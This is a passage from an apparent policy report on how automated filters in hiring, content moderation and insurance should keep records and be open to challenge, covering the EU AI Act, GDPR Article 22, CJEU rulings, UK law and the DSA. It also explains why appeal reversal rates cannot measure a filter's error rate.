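| AI Act, Article 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
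| California's employment regulations | Employer | Keep automated-decision data for at least four years | 1 October 2025 |

The December date covers the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Filters in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer that installs a filter in 2027 and never significantly changes it may therefore never have to keep its logs under the Act.

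It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's logging duties cover discarded cases. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Article 12 says only that the logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system. The one detailed list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Those logs must record when the system was used, which database it searched, who verified the results and which input led to a match. They don't have to include a face that the system wrongly failed to match, which is the equivalent of a discarded case.

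For hiring, the sensible reading is that the log should include low-scoring applications, because an employer can't tell whether a filter disadvantages older applicants by looking only at the applicants it passed. But a vendor could argue that totals are enough, and no court can settle the question before the duty applies.

The vendor's duty, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployer's, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, both apply to logs "under their control." The vendor may hold the score while the employer holds the record of which files recruiters opened. Both could comply fully, yet nobody could combine the two records unless the contract provided for it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over applications going back to 2017, and under a six-month policy nearly all of those logs would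 have been gone.

California's rule is better for discarded applicants. It covers the data that an automated system uses or produces, including data about individual applicants, so an employer would have to keep both the warehouse applicant's CV and her score of 0.74 even though no recruiter saw them. But it only requires the employer to preserve records, so the employer wouldn't have to write down why it chose a cutoff of 0.80.

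The AI Act's separate rules on technical documentation come closer to requiring a decision record, because a vendor must describe its main design choices and its reasons for them. Those rules would probably cover the career-gap penalty, but they wouldn't cover the finance director's budget or the threshold that the head of recruitment chose after buying the product. Neither the Act's logging duties nor California's rule covers ordinary content moderation or the selection of training data.

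### Whether software is easier to inspect than a recruiter

Before employers had filters, recruiters skimmed CVs and rejected most of them, usually without recording why. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued that software could make such decisions easier to examine. A recruiter may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, and nobody can repeat the recruiter's original decision with one detail of a CV changed. With software, an investigator can inspect the data and goal its builders chose and test how it treats different inputs.

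To test the warehouse applicant's case, the investigator would resubmit her application with the two years of caring replaced by two years of ordinary employment. If the score rises from 0.74 to 0.83, she lost the place in the queue because of the employment gap. An AI judge may score the same application slightly differently each time, so the investigator should run each version perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. Repeating the test on a few hundred other applications would show whether she was an exception.

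Kleinberg and colleagues made their claim conditional on rules that require organisations to keep the necessary records. For a filter, the test works only if:

- the company stored the application exactly as the filter received it
- the vendor can still run the same model with the same prompt
- somebody independent of both companies is allowed to run it
- the decision record covers the choices that people made around the model.

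A record can easily fail the second condition. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the system that sorts applications for temporary visas to Canada. In its own impact assessment, the government endorses retraining the models every three months. Unless the department keeps the old versions, someone who questions a result after six months could be testing a model that has been retrained twice since then. Vendors that rely on another company's language model may be unable to keep old versions.

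The comparison with human judgement is persuasive when these conditions hold. Caputo similarly observes that legal requirements for officials to give their true reasons have had limited effect, because it is hard to see into human reasoning. Human triage may also leave few records. Analysts at Barcelona's employment agency, for instance, left no record of why they omitted people from shortlists. But a filter without records is arguably worse than a recruiter, since a lawyer can question the recruiter under oath. The test can also show only why the filter made its choices, not why a recruiter opened a file and then rejected it.

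### Privacy, gaming and cost

Keeping case records means storing the personal details of people the organisation rejected. The warehouse company would hold about 1,800 unread CVs, some of which mention illness, pregnancy or family troubles. A thief could steal them, and a future employer might want to know who else had rejected an applicant. The company can reduce these risks by storing the short entries (score, threshold, model version and outcome) separately from the CVs and restricting access to both. It can delete most CVs once the period for legal claims has passed, but nobody can then rerun those applications.

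Protecting privacy can also make discrimination harder to detect. An auditor can't tell whether a filter disadvantages disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow vendors and deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data, show that nothing less intrusive would work, and delete it afterwards. The amendments don't require deployers to look for bias.

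Detailed records could also help people to cheat. If spammers learn that posts scoring under 0.70 escape review, they will rewrite their posts to score 0.69. That is a good reason to keep a moderation filter's threshold from the public, but the threshold should still be recorded. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats disclosure as separate choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. A court could see last year's threshold in confidence while the public sees only how often the filter errs. For a warehouse job, gaming seems a small danger. Applicants who learned about the penalty might describe their years of caring as work, which would arguably make their applications more accurate.

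Sometimes it even makes sense to keep information from the reviewer. According to *Is This Not Enough?*, Canadian visa officers aren't told the sorting rules or shown the system's analysis, so that neither sways their decisions. This may reduce automation bias, but the officers, like the Dutch benefits officials, then can't notice a bad rule, so the record has to be available to someone who can.

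Storing the records costs little. At one kilobyte per entry, case records for the 980,000 posts that the example platform discards each day would fill about 360 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The posts themselves take up much more space, but the platform already stores those that stay online. Staff time costs more, particularly for decision records, though the warehouse company's four entries might take an afternoon. Caputo, who favours more documentation of AI, describes how a recent revision of an American air-pollution standard took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Requiring that much work for every threshold would be absurd. He would ask for less detail where less is at stake, and he concedes that his proposal fails if the cost of audits grows as fast as the systems' complexity.

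If a system records everything, an investigator may receive ten million lines of log and never find the one that matters. Cobbe and colleagues note that organisations sometimes provide too much information on purpose. They recommend records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for them.

### False explanations and unread logs

Developers can ask an AI judge to explain each score, but Caputo warns that language models produce plausible explanations that don't reflect what drove the result. The judge might write that the warehouse applicant had "limited experience with stock systems". If a rerun with such experience added leaves her score at 0.74, and a rerun without the career gap raises it to 0.83, the explanation is wrong about the cause. The case record can include the judge's explanation, labelled as model output, but an investigator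 should trust the reruns over it. Human explanations can be just as unreliable, and investigators can't check them by rerunning the decision.

The more serious objection is that good logs change nothing if nobody with power reads them. Cigna's internal documents showed how little time its doctors spent on each claim, but the public learned this only when journalists obtained the documents. Caputo suggests that auditors look for reviewers who, like these doctors, work too fast to be checking, and for reviewers who never overrule the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide for smaller companies from the privacy profession, says that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to act, a defined trigger for stepping in and a route for escalation.

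Outsiders also need a reason to believe the record. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, observes that a log in the operator's own format and database mainly gives the operator's account. Advance commitments help make the record credible, as does giving someone else a copy soon after the events.

Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain documents, including a filter's records, through the authority that supervises the AI market. That authority can request them from the vendor or the deployer. But the agency still has to know that there is something to ask about, and an applicant the filter rejected may be the only person who could tell it.

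## How people can challenge a filter's decision

To challenge a filter, people first have to know that it decided something about them. The warehouse applicant received a letter, but it mentioned only a required score. When hiring software fails to resurface someone for a new job, that person hears nothing. A user who reports a post can see that the post is still up, but can't tell whether a moderator rejected the report or nobody opened it.

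A working challenge needs five things:

1. *Notice* that somebody or something made a decision, and that software took part.
2. *A reason* specific enough to argue with. "You scored 0.74" isn't, but "your two-year career gap cost you 0.09" is.
3. *A route around the filter.* If the same model sorts the appeals, it may discard the appeal as well.
4. *A person with authority* to change the result, and time to look at the case.
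5. *Correction of the rule* as well as the case. If the applicant wins an interview but the penalty for career gaps stays, other carers will go on losing theirs.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

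The word "solely" lets a company that scores people defend itself easily by saying that its client makes the decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA said this to a woman after it had given a lender negative information about her and the lender had turned her down. When she asked what it knew about her, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

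Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a credit score. Software alone had produced the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

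The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Workday's applicants face much the same problem.

The ruling moves legal responsibility to the company that produces the score. That company now needs one of the three exceptions and has to explain its scoring. The reasoning applies well to filters, because the CJEU looked at what happened to people with low scores and didn't ask whether a high score guaranteed a loan. A recruiter who reads only the files labelled "strong" may reject most of those applicants too, but applicants with a lower label are always rejected.

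The SCHUFA ruling has limits, though. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. They set no percentage for how often a lender must follow the score, so a lender that sometimes approves low scorers could argue that its own staff decide. SCHUFA also ran its scoring as its own business, whereas many hiring vendors process applications on an employer's instructions, which normally leaves the employer with the duties under Article 22. A filter also needs a cutoff, and only the bank could explain why it chose the one it did, even if SCHUFA could explain the score.

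The ruling didn't end SCHUFA's scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law provided an exception.

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU addressed explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this could not be the assessment behind the operator's refusal.

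The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, since few people could understand either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

For the warehouse applicant, such an explanation might read: "With two years of paid work in place of your two years of caring, you would have scored 0.83." She could dispute that, and an investigator could check it by rerunning her application. But the explanation leaves out the recruiters' limit of 200 files, which has nothing to do with her personal data. The judgment doesn't settle whether the "procedure" includes how a company chose its threshold. It probably should, because otherwise she can't understand why 0.74 wasn't enough.

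A company can't refuse access just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The same procedure applies to data about other people, which can help to check an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A court could use such a list to check whether the rule as described fits the other people's scores.

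### Article 86 and the amendments of 2026

Both judgments concern decisions that count as solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person played a real part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools. People whom the decision significantly affects, and who believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision reconsidered.

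Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. That duty now has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

It is less clear when people can use Article 86. White & Case explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed most high-risk duties in the Act's third chapter until December 2027. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on one reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the third chapter, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any systems yet.

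The GDPR may change too, as the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 that would revise Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that organisations must obey whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters most to people who don't know that a filter rejected them, because they can't use a right to object.

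EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), had new wording under which an automated decision could fall within the contract exception as necessary even if a person could have made it instead. An employer with 2,000 applications could then more easily claim that automated decisions were necessary, even though its recruiters could in principle read them all.

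The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The UK's new rule

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and have a human intervene when asked.

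The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a manager's click doesn't stop a decision from counting as solely automated. In the ICO's example, the manager glanced at the candidates marked red before rejecting them, so those candidates would be entitled to these safeguards.

This definition is an improvement, but the wider change shifts work from organisations to individuals. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are meaningfully involved won't send the notices, and the people it rejects would have to work out for themselves that the law covers them.

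### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons and disclose in it any use of automation to find the post or make the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them by automation alone.

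A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, but the platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision. The smallest platforms are exempt from most of these duties.

By early 2026, according to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed roughly 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users win some cases by default because the platform didn't supply the disputed post.

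The DSA also protects people who report illegal content. The platform has to acknowledge the report, tell the person what it decided and say whether it used automation. The person can then complain about the decision, including an automated decision to leave the post up, with the same guarantee of human involvement. Meta's systems closed the Scottish councillor's appeal without a person seeing it. The DSA would forbid this for a complaint it covers, but Scotland is outside the EU.

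The right to complain is harder to apply to reports that nobody prioritises. The DSA requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content diligently and without undue delay, but it sets no deadline. While a report waits in the queue, the user has no decision to complain about. Meta has closed unread reports after 48 hours, which seems difficult to reconcile with the duty of diligence, though a platform could call the closure a decision and invite the user to complain. The protection is also less certain if the user reports a breach of the platform's own rules rather than of the law. If nobody reports a post and the filter passes over it, nobody has a right to complain.

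A platform can have a complaints system that doesn't work. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals broke the DSA because they didn't seem to let users add explanations or evidence. The councillor's case depended on what the clip implied about refugees, which a user would need to explain.

Measured against the five needs, the laws compare as follows:

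| | Notice | Specific reason | Route around the filter | Person with authority | Correction of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | General notice when the organisation collects the data | On request | If the decision is solely automated | If the decision is solely automated | Not for others affected |
| AI Act | Once the duty applies | On request | None | None | Not for others affected |
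| UK rules | Yes | Information about the decision | If the decision is solely automated | If the decision is solely automated | Not for others affected |
| DSA, removed post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the platform | Not for others affected |
| DSA, reported illegal post | Once the platform decides | Often only the outcome | Once the platform decides | Once the platform decides | Not for others affected |

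The last column is the weakest because a company that loses one challenge has no specific duty to search for other people whom the same rule harmed. Some general duties come close. Very large platforms must assess the risks their systems create, and the CJEU said in the SCHUFA ruling that national laws authorising automated decisions must require companies to minimise errors. But the warehouse company could still give one applicant her interview and leave the penalty for career gaps in place.

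### Why appeals can't measure error

Neither a small number of successful appeals nor a high reversal rate shows how accurate a filter is, though companies sometimes cite the first as evidence of accuracy and their critics cite the second as evidence of inaccuracy. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth illustrates why.

In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims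 but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue.

It is tempting to conclude that nH Predict was wrong 90% of the time. Suppose, though, that UnitedHealth denied 100,000 claims and that patients appealed 0.2% of them, or 200. If 180 of those appeals succeeded, there were at least 180 wrong denials. The other 99,800 might all have been correct or all have been wrong. If a is the share of denials that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, then

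**a × r ≤ error rate ≤ a × r + (1 − a),**

assuming that every appeal reached the right answer. Here the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

More appeals narrow the range only slowly. The health research organisation KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023. They fully or partly won 81.7% of those appeals.

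| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 97.9% |
| Invented example | 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |

The extremes are implausible, but we can't tell from appeals alone where in the range the overall error rate lies. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But some patients with the strongest cases are too ill to fill in the forms. A denial may also be reversed because the patient sent a document later or because the insurer found it cheaper to pay.

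An independent check of 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed would reveal far more. If 80 of them were wrong, the error rate among all unappealed denials would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. This again applies the elusion test, here to people who gave up or never knew they could object. Similarly, a 30% reversal rate in the DSA's figures covers only decisions that somebody challenged, and mostly reflects posts that platforms removed.

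Appeals are still useful for revealing how a system fails. The 180 successful ones in the example could show that nH Predict was underestimating recovery times for a particular injury. A falling reversal rate is more ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or the staff who hear appeals may have become stricter.

### Challenging a filter together

A group of rejected people can see a pattern that one person's result doesn't show. Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal, helped by a union and a campaign organisation, used the GDPR to ask Uber for their data as a group. They also took the company to court in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court held that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated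 decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 of the GDPR to a later €825 million fine against Uber over automated decisions about drivers.

The proposed amendments to the GDPR could make such campaigns harder. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse data requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council's June draft gives examples of abuse, such as trying to provoke a refusal so as to demand compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Neither example describes what the drivers did, but a company facing a labour dispute would have a new argument for delay. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the Commission's proposal to weaken workers' data rights.

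Groups can also seek court orders that require a company to stop a practice affecting everyone, a remedy that individual challenges rarely produce. EU law allows approved consumer organisations to seek such orders against breaches of the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. In America, Mobley's suit against Workday has brought thousands of applicants together to contest how software ranked them. Both routes depend on getting enough data to show a common pattern, and one company may hold that data while another controls it.

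### Designing a filter to be challenged

Some researchers argue that organisations should plan for disputes when they build a system. Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and Doorn (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed earlier research and drew out five features of a contestable system. For the warehouse filter, they might look like this:

| Feature | What the warehouse company could do |
|---|---|
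| Built-in safeguards | Send every application to a recruiter if a career gap alone pushed it below the threshold |
| Interactive control | Show applicants what the software read from their CVs and let them correct it before scoring |
| Explanations | State the threshold, and which facts would have changed the result |
| Requests for human review | Let a recruiter who can't see the score reread a rejected file |
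| Tools for outside scrutiny | Let an auditor rerun applications with one detail changed |

The second feature probably takes the least effort, since a single email could catch a misread date before the filter used it. It also reaches every applicant, including those who would never appeal.

Alfrink and colleagues also list practices for developers, such as involving people who are likely to disagree about what the system should do. They regard that disagreement as useful information. In the warehouse case, a carer on the panel might have objected to the penalty before anyone lost an interview.

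The framework is a synthesis of other people's research, so it doesn't show that these features produce better decisions. In a later study, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a film about an imaginary city whose residents could dispute the work of camera-equipped cars. Among other difficulties, the civil servants questioned whether a city would have the capacity to respond. An appeal system that invites objections and then ignores them might be worse than none, since the deployer can cite it as a safeguard.

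### What challenges cost

Organisations install filters because their reviewers are short of time, and reviewing challenges takes up that same time. If a tenth of the 1,800 applicants whom the warehouse company's recruiters never reached asked for a review, the recruiters would have 180 files to read on top of the original 200. On the example platform, challenges to 1% of the 980,000 daily discards would use up almost half the reviewers' capacity. A deployer could reduce the load by grouping challenges that raise the same complaint, so that one decision about career gaps, for example, settles 50 files.

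Delay can make a successful challenge useless. Outside dispute bodies under the DSA normally have 90 days to decide, and by then most people who would ever see a post have already seen it. In a dispute over a €10 phone contract, an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to enforce the ruling more than five years later. If a job has already been filled, guaranteeing that a human reads the person's next application might be a better remedy than reopening the vacancy.

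People also abuse complaint systems. A group can report the same opponent hundreds of times, or a spammer can appeal every removal. The DSA therefore requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. That is sensible, but a platform may use software to identify these people, which would put another filter in front of the appeals.

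The least visible problem with appeals is that some groups use them more than others. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 100 people from each of two groups. In the first group, 20% appeal because they know the system, have time and write the language well. In the second, 5% do. If 80% of appeals succeed, the company corrects 16 mistakes in the first group and four in the second, so the second group ends up worse off even though the filter treated both equally badly. If the company then retrains the filter on successful appeals, the filter will also have four times as many corrected examples from the first group to learn from. Rereading a random sample of rejected applications would find, on average, as many errors from one group as from the other, and nobody would have to appeal.
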